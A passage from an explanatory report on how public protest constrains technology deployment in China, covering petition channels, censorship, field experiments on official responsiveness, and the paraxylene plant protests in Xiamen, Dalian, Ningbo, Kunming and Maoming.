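# How public backlash constrains technology deployment in authoritarian states

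## How the Chinese state handles public anger

Public backlash against a technology is any form of opposition to it, including marches, strikes, lawsuits, petitions and large numbers of angry posts. Authoritarian governments hold no elections they could lose, so they don't risk being voted out for ignoring backlash, as democratic governments do. Some have still cancelled factories, scrapped apps or rewritten rules after the public objected.

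Most of the research on this question concerns China, where the Communist Party promotes new technology as national policy but also judges its officials on whether they keep the peace. Political scientists call such a system "responsive authoritarianism", in which officials rule without competitive elections and keep political control but meet some public demands. The recorded concessions, meaning changes officials make in response to backlash, mostly concern deployment, which is putting a technology into use among the public, at work or in government, rather than inventing or building it. One reason is that deployment affects people who can complain, such as a factory's neighbours or an app's users.

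### Central and local government

Beijing sets policy, and provinces, cities, counties and townships have wide discretion over how to carry it out. A central plan may call for more chemical output, but a city government picks the site, signs the contract with the company and issues the permits. At each level the party secretary outranks the mayor or county magistrate. Both are appointed, transferred and promoted by the level above, not elected by voters.

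Higher authorities judge local officials on growth and stability. The political scientist Yongshun Cai explains in *Power Structure and Regime Resilience* (2008) that county and township party secretaries commonly sign a "responsibility contract" with the authorities above them, which lists social stability among their tasks. City secretaries may not sign one, but their superiors still assess them on stability. In many places stability has been a veto target, so a bad riot cancels good marks for everything else. The work of preventing and containing unrest is called *weiwen*, or stability maintenance.

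A new plant counts as growth because it brings investment, tax revenue and jobs. If ten thousand people march against it, it also becomes a stability problem, and the party secretary who approved it has to justify the decision. Backlash rarely threatens the party, and it gets much of its force from the damage it can do to an individual official's career.

Cai also explains why the central government might prefer to let local governments choose how to respond to protests, within limits, and to step in itself only in a small number of cases. No government can be sure how a protest will develop, since concessions may encourage other people to make demands and force may make the crowd grow. If local police beat protesters, the blame falls on local authorities rather than Beijing. A 1998 central directive sets some of the limits. Officials must consider whether a crowd's demands are political,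 whether there is organised violence or deliberate confrontation, and whether the protest has overseas support. They may not use force against peaceful, non-political action by citizens with legitimate demands, and police facing such a crowd may not carry weapons. A University of Utah dissertation, *Contentious politics and political stability in contemporary China*, likewise credits the division of responsibility between central and local government for the regime's stability while protest increased.

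The system depends on superiors who want to know about problems. A county's top leaders answer directly to the province, so only the province can discipline them effectively. Cai mentions legal cases in which the central government knew of a problem but refused to intervene because provincial leaders were involved. Sometimes officials miss reports for more trivial reasons. During one riot in Anhui province, in which the crowd burned police cars and injured six officers, the local party secretary was out of town with his mistress and switched off his phone because the calls annoyed him.

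Under this division of labour, a city can cancel a plant while Beijing still wants more of the same kind, so a successful local protest may leave national policy unchanged.

### Where a complaint goes

A woman who learns that her township has approved a battery-recycling plant next to her son's school can complain in several ways. Every level of government runs a petition office, part of a system called *xinfang* ("letters and visits"), which accepts complaints on paper, in person and online. By 2018 more than half of petitions were made online, according to a *People's Daily* report cited by Cai and Chen (2022). Many cities also take complaints through a web form called the mayor's mailbox and a telephone hotline, 12345. She can ask a neighbourhood mediation committee for help or sue the environmental bureau, although the party controls the judiciary, according to the British government's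 *Country policy and information note* (2026) on opposition to the Chinese state. She can also post a video or gather with her neighbours outside the township office.

A resident who objects to a plant might first call the government hotline. The operator forwards her complaint to the office responsible, probably the township that approved the plant or the bureau that issued its permit, so the first official to read it may be the one it is about. If the reply is that the plant meets all standards, she can file a formal petition. Under national rules, an office has 15 days to decide whether to take up a petition and 60 days to settle it, with a possible 30-day extension. If she is dissatisfied with the answer, she can ask the next level up to review it, and then ask the level above that to review that decision. The official route ends after the second review.

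Local officials' superiors see much of the public's anger as statistics. Beijing's city government, for instance, ranks its districts and townships by how many hotline complaints they answered, how many they resolved and how many callers were satisfied. One unhappy caller barely affects such a ranking, but fifty callers complaining about the same plant have a noticeable effect. A crowd at the gate is even more visible to superiors, and it breaks the petition rules, which limit a joint complaint to five representatives.

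If a petitioner takes her case to Beijing, officials from her county may send someone to bring her home, because her presence there reflects badly on them. The trip may not help her much. Cai and Chen cite a 2015 *Southern Metropolis News* report that the central authorities had rejected most of the petitions presented to them, and a later case in which a court convicted a woman of causing disruption through illegal petitioning.

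A video posted online might reach a county Party secretary, or the secretary's superior, faster than a formal complaint, because central and local governments in China pay companies to monitor public opinion online. ChinaFile's *Methodology*, which accompanies an investigation of that industry, describes some 3,100 procurement notices from government offices for such goods and services.

Each time residents take a complaint to a higher authority or a wider public, the plant becomes harder for the local official to defend and the risk to her grows. Researchers have measured parts of this by sending officials test complaints. Many people lose patience with the process. Kevin Slaten leads research on the China Dissent Monitor, a protest database at Freedom House, an American pro-democracy organisation. He thinks people often turn to public protest because they do not trust the official channels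 or find that they do not work.

### Rightful resistance

Her best argument may come from Chinese law, which requires an environmental impact assessment for a plant like this one. If the township skipped a step, she can present herself as defending the law against officials who broke it. Kevin O'Brien and Lianjiang Li named this tactic in *Rightful Resistance in Rural China* (2006), a study of villagers who quoted central policies and laws to local officials who were ignoring those rules. Rightful resisters stay near the edge of permitted channels and hold the powerful to their stated commitments, while seeking allies elsewhere in the state and trying to win over the wider public.

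The tactic makes repression harder to justify because it places the protest in the category that the 1998 directive treats as legitimate and non-political. But it works only if protesters have a rule or promise to quote, and for a new technology there may be none yet. It also requires someone higher up who disagrees with the local official, or who at least does not want to be seen agreeing. When Beijing and the township want the same thing equally strongly, appealing to Beijing against the township fails.

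### Censorship and policing

Article 35 of China's constitution guarantees freedom of speech, assembly and demonstration, but according to the British note, the party does not tolerate protests that challenge its leadership. The state watches people it expects to become activists more closely, through what The Diplomat's *Grassroots Protests Are Frequent in Xi Jinping’s China* (2022) describes as a "targeted population" system. It tends to treat these people and independent organisations more harshly than neighbours who share a single grievance.

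Police also often intervene against ordinary protesters. AsiaNews (2026), a Catholic news agency, reviewed protests in more than twenty provinces and municipalities and found police intervention in around two-thirds of them, with beatings and arrests in over a third. Police were harshest at protests about lost investments and rural land, and more restrained with construction workers demanding back pay. Treatment may be getting rougher for some groups. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor Issue 12* (2026) found evidence of repression in 48 percent of protests by small-business owners since January 2025, up from 39 percent before. Cai and Chen see such changes as part of a longer shift. They argue that a central government that puts social control first, as it has under Xi Jinping, signals to local governments that it will tolerate coercion, and that large collective actions have become uncommon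 as a result.

Force can also make a protest bigger. In August 2025 hundreds of people in Jiangyou, in Sichuan province, gathered at the government building over what they saw as a feeble official response to a video of students beating a teenage girl. Police moved against them, and by that evening thousands were in the streets, some chanting "give us back democracy." A harsh crackdown and broad online censorship followed. In Chongqing in June 2026 a crowd protested outside the home of a man who had reportedly adopted cats and dogs to kill them. Police detained several people on the first day, which drew in more residents, and the protest lasted until a crackdown on the fourth morning. Freedom House blames the early, reflexive use of police for the growth of both protests. That is plausible, but both come from a set of about 30 cases that Freedom House chose because they were large, so the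 set leaves out protests that police ended quickly.

Censorship keeps people who did not see a protest from learning about it. On February 12, 2026, a few weeks before the annual session of the national legislature, the Cyberspace Administration of China ordered platforms to remove or hide content that "incites negative feelings." Freedom House's preliminary estimate is that protest posts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, fell by half from March to June, compared with the year before the campaign. This censorship probably also makes concessions less risky for officials, because if few people hear that a neighbourhood marched and won, other neighbourhoods are less likely to try it.

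### Four responses

Cai's *Collective Resistance in China* sorts local governments' responses to protest into four types. Officials can ignore the protest (which Cai calls tolerance), repress it, concede while punishing some of the protesters, or concede in full.

Two clashes in 2005 show the state repressing one protest and combining concessions with punishment in another. In Dongzhou, a village in Guangdong province, residents resisted a power-station project and police shot several of them dead. According to Cai, the city government then controlled the village tightly for months and cut off information to outsiders, while police hunted for participants. In Dongyang, in Zhejiang province, villagers fought police over chemical factories that they blamed for poisoning their land. By Cai's account, more than 140 people went to hospital, most of them police and officials, including a deputy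 mayor. Most of the factories then closed or moved. The head and two deputy heads of the environmental protection bureau were among the officials penalised, and a court convicted some of the villagers. Conceding while punishing removes the grievance but still shows people that organising is dangerous.

An everyday example of full concession is a building crew that gets its unpaid wages and goes home. Ignoring a protest is probably the most common response and certainly the hardest to study. Cai's 2008 collection of cases has only four that local governments tolerated or ignored, which Cai explains by noting that a case was included only if somebody had reported its result. Collections of famous protests against technologies will have the same problem, since protests that change nothing seldom become famous.

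### How much protest there is

China's police used to count what they call mass incidents, and Cai uses totals of 10,000 for 1994 and 30,000 for 2000. The authorities stopped publishing such figures in the mid-2000s and have arrested people inside the country who tried to gather the information themselves, according to Global Voices' *Chinese citizens find ways to dissent despite the risks* (2023). The China Dissent Monitor therefore works from abroad. Since June 2022 its staff have collected cases from news reports, civil society groups and Chinese social media, helped by a machine-learning tool built by Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese organisation. They prioritise collective action in public places but also include some online and individual dissent.

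The monitor's latest count, for July to September 2026, logged 948 events, or about ten a day, according to 吳賜山's (2026) report for the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk, *中國「異見」遍地開花！*. That was 12 percent more than the previous quarter's 846 but 33 percent fewer than in the same quarter of 2025. Workers led 44 percent of the protests, homeowners 27 percent and rural residents 9 percent. The monitor has logged 16,845 events since it began.

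Freedom House attributes the drop in that last figure to heavier censorship rather than calm. The earlier trend supports this explanation. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor Issue 11* (2026) put the 2025 total at 5,343, up 44 percent from 3,704 in 2024. The February campaign then cut off much of the supply of posts, so the 2026 figures cannot show whether protest has fallen, and comparing figures from before and after February is of very little use.

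Freedom House's China Dissent Monitor has other gaps. Staff have to save posts quickly because some may disappear within minutes. Ethnic and religious minorities and activists rarely appear on Chinese social media because the state watches them more closely, so the monitor has to find them through specialist groups. Cuts to American foreign funding took the database offline for part of 2025, and Freedom House's *Past Issues* page has no quarterly report for October 2024 to June 2025 or for January to March 2026. In 2024, when the database held 6,400 events, Freedom House (2024) already called its count "very likely an undercount."

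The number of events is also a poor guide to their size, since a one-person protest and a march of thousands each count as one event. The main categories describe who protested (workers, homeowners, villagers), and someone marching against a chemical plant could be in any of them. The counts show that public protest is routine in China despite the risks, but they don't include a figure for protests against technology.

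### A scale of outcomes

Cai's four responses describe what officials do to protesters. Officials can jail a protest's leaders and still cancel the project, or leave everyone alone and build it anyway, so what happens to the technology is a separate question, with seven possible outcomes.

| Outcome | What happens to the technology |
|---|---|
| Cancelled | Officials or the company abandon the project or withdraw the product. |
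| Relocated | The project goes ahead in another place. |
| Delayed | The start or the spread is put off, and the plan survives. |
| Redesigned | It goes into use, or stays in use, with changes to how it works or to the rules around it. |
| Compensated | It goes ahead, and the people who bear the cost receive money or other benefits. |
| Continued | It goes on as before. |
| Expanded | Its use grows after the backlash. |

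According to a second AsiaNews (2026) report, more than a thousand farmers on the island of Hainan besieged a farm belonging to the state-owned Hainan Rubber Group on October 31, 2025, because the company had taken their land and felled their trees. The farmers smashed cars and equipment, and the company had to compensate them, which AsiaNews calls a rare victory.

One case can have several outcomes. A plant may move and compensate its new neighbours, and a product may return redesigned after a delay. The apparent outcome also depends on when the case is assessed, because a project that looked cancelled in the week of the protest march may turn out five years later to have been relocated.

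## Experiments on when officials respond

When a city cancels a plant after a protest march, the march may be the reason, but the investor might also have run out of money, or the province might have changed its plans. A single case can't separate these explanations. To isolate the effect of a complaint's wording, researchers have sent many government offices nearly identical complaints, randomly assigned which office gets which version, and compared what the offices do. Because the assignment is random, a large difference in the responses must come from the wording.

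The best-known experiments on when Chinese officials respond deal with welfare benefits, factory pollution and censored posts. None tested opposition to a new technology, but they show what makes local officials act when they could safely do nothing.

### Requests to 2,103 county governments

Most Chinese county governments run an online forum where residents can post questions and complaints. Staff answer the messages or forward them to the relevant department, and typically send summaries to the county's top officials. In *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, Chen, Pan and Xu (2016) found forums for 2,227 of China's 2,869 counties and managed to post a message on 2,103 of them.

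Each message came from an invented man with a common name. He and his wife had lost their jobs, his mother was ill, his son's school fees were hard to pay, and the neighbourhood's residential committee had told him that he did not qualify for *dibao*, China's minimum-income benefit. He asked whether the county could help. About a quarter of the counties received only this. In the others, the researchers added one of three things:

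- a hint of collective action, in which he mentioned that people around him had the same problem and that, without help, they would "try to figure out what we can do together"
- a warning that he would have to report the problem to higher-level officials
- a claim that he was a long-standing Communist Party member who had always followed its leadership.

The researchers checked the forums after 10 and 20 working days and counted any reply that was not automated, even one that only asked for more details.

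| What the message added | Any reply | Public reply | Any reply, as a share of all 2,869 counties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 21% | 23% |
| Hint of collective action | 42% | 32% | 31% |
| Warning of a report to superiors | 40% | 26% | 30% |
| Claim of party loyalty | 36% | 25% | 26% |

The hint of collective action raised the reply rate by 10 percentage points, or about a third, and the warning raised it by 8. The difference between the two could be due to chance, as could the 4-point gain from claiming party loyalty. The researchers kept the hint very mild for ethical reasons, and most people who commented on the design beforehand thought it too weak to have a measurable effect.

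*Exploring Why Authoritarian Regimes Are Responsive to Ordinary Citizens*, Pan and Xu's summary on a University of California San Diego website, includes a chart with lower reply rates, starting at 23 percent instead of 32 for the plain message. Both figures come from the same 166 replies. The researchers assigned the plain message to 717 counties but could post it in only 519, and 166 is 32 percent of 519 and 23 percent of 717. The lower figure counts counties without a working forum as not answering. The higher figure better reflects how officials behave because it includes only counties where the message was posted. Counting all assigned counties also shrinks the effects, to about 8 percentage points for the hint and 7 for the warning. Jinwen Wu, a predoctoral fellow supervised by Xu, later reran the analysis on the original data and got matching results with both methods, which checks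 the calculations but does not repeat the experiment.

A baseline reply rate of a third is not low by international standards. Pan and Xu compare it with rates of about 20 percent for American state legislators and about 40 percent for members of Congress on certain issues.

Officials also had some choice over who saw their answer. Fewer than 5 percent of the forums publish messages immediately, and a county can reply on the open forum or privately, by email or in the user's account. The hint of collective action raised the rate of public replies by almost 11 percentage points. The warning about superiors raised it by 5 points, an increase that is statistically significant only after adjusting for region and type of forum. Chen and colleagues suggest that a public answer reaches everyone who shares the grievance and shows them the government is acting, while an official worried about a superior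 would rather settle the matter privately. The results are consistent with this explanation, but the experiment did not test it.

The hint also improved the content of replies. Of all the counties assigned to each version, 19 percent gave the man specific information on how to get the benefit when he mentioned his neighbours, compared with 13 percent when he didn't. The warning raised this share to 17 percent but also led to more brush-offs, such as a note that he had not included his address.

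It is less clear why officials care about unrest. They may fear for their careers, since their superiors judge them on stability. Or they may find unrest a nuisance, because it takes up their time and scares away investors from whom some of them make money. Chen and colleagues cannot tell these motives apart. The difference matters because officials who respond only to protect their careers would have no reason to continue if the central government stopped punishing them for unrest.

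### Complaints about polluting factories

A forum reply takes an official a few minutes. *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) measured whether factories cut their pollution, which costs businesses money.

China requires its biggest industrial polluters to have sensors that report their emissions every hour to regulators and the public. The experiment covered all 24,620 plants in this system, which produce more than three-quarters of the country's industrial emissions. Local regulators can already see which plants exceed the limits, yet more than a third did so at some point in 2019. A complaint about one of these plants therefore shows regulators that somebody is unhappy about the pollution, but gives them no new information about the pollution itself.

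The researchers randomly assigned one in seven plants to a control group, for which they filed no complaints, five in seven to a private group and one in seven to a public group. Every day from May to December 2020, the team identified plants that had exceeded a limit the day before. Graduate students checked each case by hand, because sensors can give false readings when a factory shuts down. Volunteers recruited through three non-governmental organisations then filed 2,941 complaints. For plants in the private group, a volunteer might send the local environmental bureau a direct message, use the environment ministry's website or hotline, or phone the company. For plants in the public group, the volunteer posted on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, and tagged the bureau's official account. The complaints had the same core content in both groups.

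On an average day, 0.94 percent of the control plants broke a pollution limit. Private complaints cut that rate by about 24 percent and public ones by about 62 percent. Public complaints also lowered the concentration of sulphur dioxide in the plants' emissions by 12.2 percent and chemical oxygen demand, a measure of water pollution, by 3.7 percent. Private complaints had much smaller effects on both, which could be due to chance. These averages include plants that never broke a limit during the experiment and so never drew a complaint.

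Nearly all of the improvement came from plants that had been breaking the rules in the weeks before. On a few visits with inspectors, the researchers noticed that almost all large plants already owned the equipment to comply, and that companies sometimes switched it off to save energy. So the concession regulators needed was fairly cheap for companies, which only had to run machines they already had.

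To test whether regulators satisfied complainers by neglecting other plants, the researchers put 95 percent of plants in a complaint group in some cities and 70 percent in others. They found no sign that plants outside the complaint groups polluted more in the 95 percent cities. Sulphur dioxide levels in the air were about 3.5 percent lower in those cities than in the others, a difference on the edge of statistical significance.

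#### Ten likes

The researchers also paid a marketing company to add about ten likes and shares to a random half of the Weibo posts. The other posts averaged fewer than one. The added likes and shares raised the chance of a reply from the bureau by about 6 percentage points, from a base of 15.5 percent. Replies were twice as long, and the chance that the bureau documented an on-site inspection rose by more than 60 percent. Because the team randomised this test by post and not by plant, it measures regulators' effort more reliably than it measures pollution.

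Buntaine and colleagues conclude that public complaints seem to shift regulators' attention from helping the economy grow towards avoiding unrest. Staff at environmental bureaus in Hebei and Jiangsu provinces told them about unofficial orders from local politicians to protect production and jobs, and about the fear that a protest over pollution could end a career. The researchers also compared cities by how far their environmental chiefs were into a five-year term. Cities with chiefs in the last three years, when promotion is closer, had more violations before the experiment began. Once it began, these chiefs responded more strongly to public complaints than chiefs early in their terms did. This pattern fits officials who tolerate pollution for the sake of growth until people get angry. It is weaker evidence than the rest because career stage was not randomly assigned, and ambitious chiefs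 may work in different kinds of cities.

In half of the private Weibo messages, volunteers added that they would take the issue to a higher level of government if it was not resolved. Unlike in the county experiment, this had no measurable effect on the regulators. Buntaine and colleagues point out that every level of government can already see the ministry's complaint system, so the threat may have been empty. A county official answering a welfare question on a local forum has more to hide from superiors. If this is right, threatening to report upwards works best where superiors would not otherwise find out. Anderson, Buntaine and two colleagues reported in 2019 that monitoring by non-governmental organisations made Chinese local governments comply better with central mandates, so pressure from above can matter in some settings.

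### What censors delete

Censors seem to worry about the same thing as county officials. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, built software that collected posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before censors reached them, and then checked repeatedly which had disappeared. They tested whether censors delete posts that criticise the state, or posts about events that could bring people together in public, whatever opinion the posts express.

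The researchers identified the events behind 87 surges in posting and compared the share of posts deleted during each surge with the share deleted at other times. The share rose by 27 percentage points on average when the event involved a protest, a crowd or a person known for organising them, but it did not rise for surges about government policy or other news. Censors also targeted pornography and criticism of censorship. Otherwise they left up even vicious attacks on officials. During protests they removed posts that supported the government as well as posts that opposed it.

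Two of the heavily censored topics show how little the subject itself mattered. The first was lead poisoning from battery factories. In January 2011, villagers in Jiangsu province gathered at a factory to demand answers, and censors deleted posts expressing anger about the poisoning. They did not treat posts about new official rules on lead this way. The second was a false rumour, after the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, that iodised salt protected people from radiation. The rumour had nothing to do with the government, but it sent crowds of shoppers rushing to buy salt.

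This method could not detect posts that a website had blocked before publication. In *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*, King, Pan and Roberts (2014) therefore opened accounts on 100 sites and submitted 1,200 posts of their own between April and July 2013. Posts about events linked to collective action, including a village protest over farmland taken for a golf course, were 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to be censored than posts about other current events. Whether a post supported or opposed the government made no clear difference. Automatic filters held back 40 percent of the submissions for review, but they were poor at identifying posts about collective action, and human censors corrected most of their mistakes.

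These results suggest that collective action both helps and hurts people fighting a plant or a product, because it gives local officials a reason to respond and censors a reason to stop others from hearing about it. An official could easily respond to a group's demands and suppress news of them at the same time.

The studies leave out people who censor themselves and people whom the police arrest for what they write. Researchers also disagree about the purpose of censorship. *Dilemma of Criticism*, an article on media censorship in China, contrasts the collective-action explanation with a 2014 study by Tai, which concluded that the party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. The tolerance that King and colleagues measured in 2011 and 2013 may also have shrunk, since the 2026 campaign against content that "incites negative feelings" could cover gloomy posts that don't mention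 collective action.

### How far the results carry

Answering a question about benefits costs a local government far less than cancelling a chemical plant. Chen and colleagues measured whether officials replied, and the applicant was fictitious, so no county had to pay him anything. They cite work by Distelhorst and Hou showing similar reply rates for questions about taxes, private business and unemployment benefits, but those are small requests too. *Online Political Participation in China*, a study of how local governments deal with online complaints, finds that the type of response depends on both the pressure a complaint creates and the cost of resolving it. Even if a 10-point rise in replies shows which kind of pressure officials notice, it is very weak evidence of how much more likely a city is to cancel a plant.

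Most of the complaints also asked officials to apply rules that already existed. *Dibao* is a national programme, and the researchers picked it partly because there was no comparable national policy for employment, housing or environmental protection. The factories in the pollution experiment were breaking limits set by the central government, which had been keen to enforce them since declaring a "war on pollution" in 2014. The volunteers were in effect practising rightful resistance, which depends on having a rule to quote. If someone objected to a new plant that met every standard, or to a legal app, even officials who wanted to help would have no violation to correct.

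The experiments also did not involve an actual crowd. In one, a man hinted that he might act together with his neighbours, and in another, a Weibo post got ten likes. Officials facing thousands of people in a square might concede far more than a forum reply, or they might call the police. Fear of unrest can also lead them to buy surveillance technology. The experiments can't show which of these responses is likelier, so that evidence has to come from the historical cases.

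A local government is probably also more likely to act on a resident's complaint about a technology if other people can see it, and more likely still if they seem ready to join in. Public and private complaints about factories had the same core content, but the public ones cut violations by more than twice as much.

### Whether officials have become less responsive under Xi

Xi Jinping became party leader in November 2012. Pan and Xu date their forum data to May 2014, before much of his tightening of control over officials and society, and the censorship studies are older. The pollution experiment took place in 2020, after nearly eight years of his rule. It shows that public complaints could still change what regulators did on an issue where the complainers and Beijing agreed.

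Evidence from later years comes mostly from records of real complaints, which makes cause and effect harder to establish. In *How institutionalized feedback works*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) analysed 238,835 messages sent through a national online petition board in 2020 and 2021, and another 793,119 from the city of Wuhan. Complaints got better replies than other messages, with more concrete information and action, even when they posed no direct threat to stability. The researchers attribute this to superiors who want to hear bad news and bureaucrats who want to avoid punishment. People who complain may have different problems from people who ask questions, so the comparison is weaker than an experiment that changes one sentence in otherwise identical letters. Still, the results suggest that officials had not stopped listening by 2021.

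Hu, Gong and Zhao (2025) argue in *Mechanical Responsiveness* that officials now respond to petitions mainly to satisfy their superiors, often without resolving the dispute. The study covers 861 online petitions from 2022 to 2024 in one district of a large Chinese city, and draws on interviews with 28 petition officials and 22 petitioners, among others. The district scores its officials on petitions much as Beijing ranks its districts on hotline complaints, but the petition office has no power to make other departments act. Officials handled simple matters well. For instance, they explained how to insure a newborn baby and had rubbish cleared from a riverbank within seven days.

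Hu and colleagues also argue that Xi's anti-corruption campaign and the recentralisation of power have left local officials with less freedom to act on what they hear, and that many have become passive for fear of making a mistake. This is a plausible explanation of how faster replies could come with fewer solutions, but their sample of petitions starts in 2022, so they can't compare it with an earlier period. *How Do Online Public Messages Affect Local Government Responsiveness in China?*, a study of 3,900 messages from 13 cities between 2011 and 2017, had already found local governments highly selective about what they answered.

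Nobody seems to have repeated the county experiment, which would be the most direct way to measure a change. The available evidence suggests that a drop in what replies achieve is more likely than a drop in their number.

These channels are also changing. The county forums grew out of a 2007 ordinance that required local governments to be more open with information, but MERICS (2024), a German research institute that studies China, reports that government transparency is declining. The Wilson Center's *Evaluating the Impact of Xi’s “Responsive Government” Reforms on Policy Deliberation* describes a shift from mechanisms that worked through communities to collecting opinions from citizens one at a time. That could give officials more information about individual grievances but fewer signs that people are organising.

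## Chemical plants, 2007–2014

Paraxylene, or PX, is a liquid made from oil that factories turn into polyester for clothes and drinks bottles. China's polyester industry grew so quickly in the 2000s that it ran short of PX. Central planners wanted more PX plants, and cities wanted the jobs and tax revenue. Between 2007 and 2014, residents of Xiamen, Dalian, Ningbo, Kunming and Maoming marched against these plants, and in each city officials soon announced a halt or made a promise. Giving up a PX plant could cost a city an investment worth billions of yuan, a far larger concession than any requested of officials in the field experiments.

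Many protesters feared that PX causes cancer, but the evidence for that is weak. The International Agency for Research on Cancer puts PX in Group 3, for substances it cannot classify either way, according to Economic Observer's *Explosion Rocks PX Factory in Fujian* (2013). But PX is flammable, and a plant that stores a lot of it can leak and burn.

### Xiamen, 2007

The Taiwanese company Xianglu planned a PX plant costing 10.8 billion yuan in Haicang, a district of Xiamen, about 7 kilometres from the city centre. The doctoral thesis *Governing Environmental Conflicts in China* (Li, 2016) describes what followed. In November 2006 Zhao Yufen, a chemist at Xiamen University, read about the plan in a local newspaper. She and five other experts wrote to the city government and met its leaders, who went ahead anyway. In March 2007, 105 members of a national advisory body, the Chinese People's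 Political Consultative Conference, proposed moving the plant. The National Development and Reform Commission, the central government's planning agency, sent a team to inspect it. The team's leader concluded that the project met all formal requirements and could not be stopped or moved.

Construction started on May 27. Three days later the executive vice-mayor announced that it had stopped, but on June 1 between 8,000 and 10,000 people marched to the city government to demand cancellation. The city then accepted the national environmental regulator's advice to assess the whole of Haicang district. The assessment, published in December, concluded that the district had room for a second city centre or a petrochemical zone, but not both. In an online vote, 55,376 people opposed the plant and 3,078 supported it. The city then said that a technical flaw had made the result inaccurate. On December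 19 the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, endorsed moving the plant. By the end of the month the city and the province had agreed to move it to Gulei, a peninsula about 90 kilometres away in the neighbouring city of Zhangzhou.

### The plant at Gulei

Officials in Gulei left "PX" out of the project's name, calling it the "Gulei Major Chemical Project". Zhangzhou's government also enlisted the courts and the party's disciplinary committee to push it through, according to Dialogue Earth's *Govt assurances on PX petchem plants vapourised after latest explosion*. Local farmers protested occasionally, without effect, according to a Reuters article that Eco-Business republished as *China struggles for solution to growing NIMBY movement*. By the end of 2013 the plant could make 1.6 million tonnes of PX a year, more than any other in China, according to a list of producers in industry analyst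 Hu's *Huge Shortfall in China's PX Output Needs to Be Narrowed* (2014).

In January 2013 the environment ministry halted construction at the Zhangzhou plant and fined the developer 200,000 yuan for starting work on a changed part of the plant before getting approval. That spring, as people in other cities protested against PX, the central government told Zhangzhou's officials to present their handling of the project as best practice. On July 30 a hydrogen pipeline cracked during a pressure test and caused an explosion, which hurt nobody. On April 6, 2015, a leak caused a much bigger explosion that injured at least 12 people and started fires that lasted more than three days, according to Chemistry World's *Twelve injured by explosion and fire caused by a leaking xylene tank*. About 30,000 residents had to leave their homes. The plant stayed shut for years before reopening under a new name.

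The people of Xiamen had good reason to worry about living 7 kilometres from the plant, though probably not because of cancer. Moving the plant put fewer people at risk, but it transferred the danger to farmers who had failed to stop the move.

### Dalian, 2011

Dalian's plant was already running when people marched against it. Fujia Dahua, a joint venture between a private company and a smaller state-owned partner, made 700,000 tonnes of PX a year about 20 kilometres from the city centre and paid 900 million yuan a year in tax. *A governance network perspective on environmental conflicts in China* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2016) traces how opposition built up. It found no report of a public hearing before planners approved the project in 2005. After the march in Xiamen, a rumour spread that Dalian had accepted the plant Xiamen had rejected. In 2009 a Dalian television reporter, Lu Renzi,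 published an open letter asking the city to halt the project. Lu got no official answer and resigned, reportedly under pressure. Explosions at a state oil company's facilities in July 2010 and July 2011 frightened residents, and on August 8, 2011 a typhoon breached one of the dykes protecting the PX plant.

Six days later more than 12,000 people gathered in the city centre. Dalian's top official, barely two months in the job, talked to protesters and promised to move the plant. Officials then delivered a letter to every apartment in the city saying that the risks of PX were low, and censors blocked the term "PX" on local social media. In December a Beijing newspaper reported on an official letter implying that the city's party committee had approved restarting the plant. By then officials were discussing whether to move every petrochemical factory in the area to Changxing Island, which would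 cost far more than moving one plant.

The official who made the broken promise may have been sincere. Liu and colleagues note that this official was new to the network of people behind the plant, and that other parts of the government still supported it. No organisation existed to make the city keep its promise, because people had protested in response to an anonymous call on social media. One local official suggested to the researchers that people would not keep protesting because it took so much time.

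According to Hu's list, the Dalian plant could make 1.4 million tonnes a year by the end of 2013, twice as much as before the protest. In 2019 a private company, Hengli, opened a PX plant on Changxing Island with a capacity of 4.5 million tonnes. The Dalian plant counts as expanded on the scale of outcomes.

### Ningbo, 2012

Ningbo's protests concerned an $8.8 billion expansion of a refinery run by the state oil company Sinopec in Zhenhai district, which included a new PX plant. Residents had complained for years about pollution from the district's chemical industry. On October 22, 2012, more than 200 people went to the district government after it published a list of villages it would resettle. News of the PX plant then reached the city centre, where over a thousand people gathered on October 26. Some threw bricks and bottles and attacked a police car. Police used tear gas and detained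 51 people, 13 of whom later received criminal convictions, according to Li's thesis. On October 28 the district government said that the PX plant would not go ahead. In Cai's terms, the official response combined concession with punishment.

National politics probably helped the protesters, because the party was about two weeks away from a once-in-a-decade change of leadership. A source close to the project told Reuters that Sinopec would probably go ahead once the anger faded, perhaps under a duller name. Zhongjin, a private firm, moved faster and opened a PX plant in Ningbo in 2015. *China to Accelerate PX Capacity Expansion* (Hu, 2013) lists a Sinopec plant in Zhenhai that had already been making PX since 2003.

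### Kunming, 2013

In Kunming, the capital of the southwestern province of Yunnan, residents protested against a large refinery in the nearby town of Anning and a plan to make 500,000 tonnes of PX a year there. Marches on May 4 and May 16 each drew about 2,000 people. The mayor promised to cancel the PX project if most residents opposed it, but officials kept the environmental assessment secret and asked state employees and students to promise not to join further protests, according to Global Voices' *China's Kunming Residents Stage Another Chemical Plant Protest* (2013). In late June the oil company PetroChina published the assessment, which rated the refinery's likely impact as acceptable.

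The refinery went ahead several years late. Enerdata, an energy research company, attributed the delays to slow approval of a pipeline and to stricter environmental rules, which forced PetroChina to change and resubmit its plans. The PX plant may never have been built. PetroChina's parent company said in May 2013 that it had no plan at that moment to make PX at the refinery, and the announcement that the refinery was ready to open did not mention PX, according to the local website GoKunming. In *PX*, Du (2019), an analyst at Sinopec, attributes all the growth in China's PX supply from 2014 to 2018 to plants in Sichuan and Ningbo.

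### Maoming, 2014

The local government of Maoming, an oil city in Guangdong province, tried to win public support for a PX plant before building it. A month before the protests, it ran a large campaign about PX safety. It also had petrochemical workers, their relatives and school students sign letters supporting the project. Chemistry World reports that the letters probably set off the protests, because people took them as a sign that the plant had already been approved.

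More than a thousand people marched in Maoming on March 30, 2014, against a planned PX plant, a joint project of the city and Sinopec. Protesters claimed that police killed several people, which the government denied, and censors deleted photographs of the violence, Common Dreams (2014) reported. The protest spread to Guangzhou, the provincial capital. Officials met some of the protesters and said that the plant would not go ahead if a majority objected. The city and Sinopec seem never to have built it. *PX Capacity Soon to Be in Surplus* (Hu, 2017) lists about 25 PX projects that companies were building or considering across China, but not Maoming's or Kunming's.

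### Ten conflicts compared

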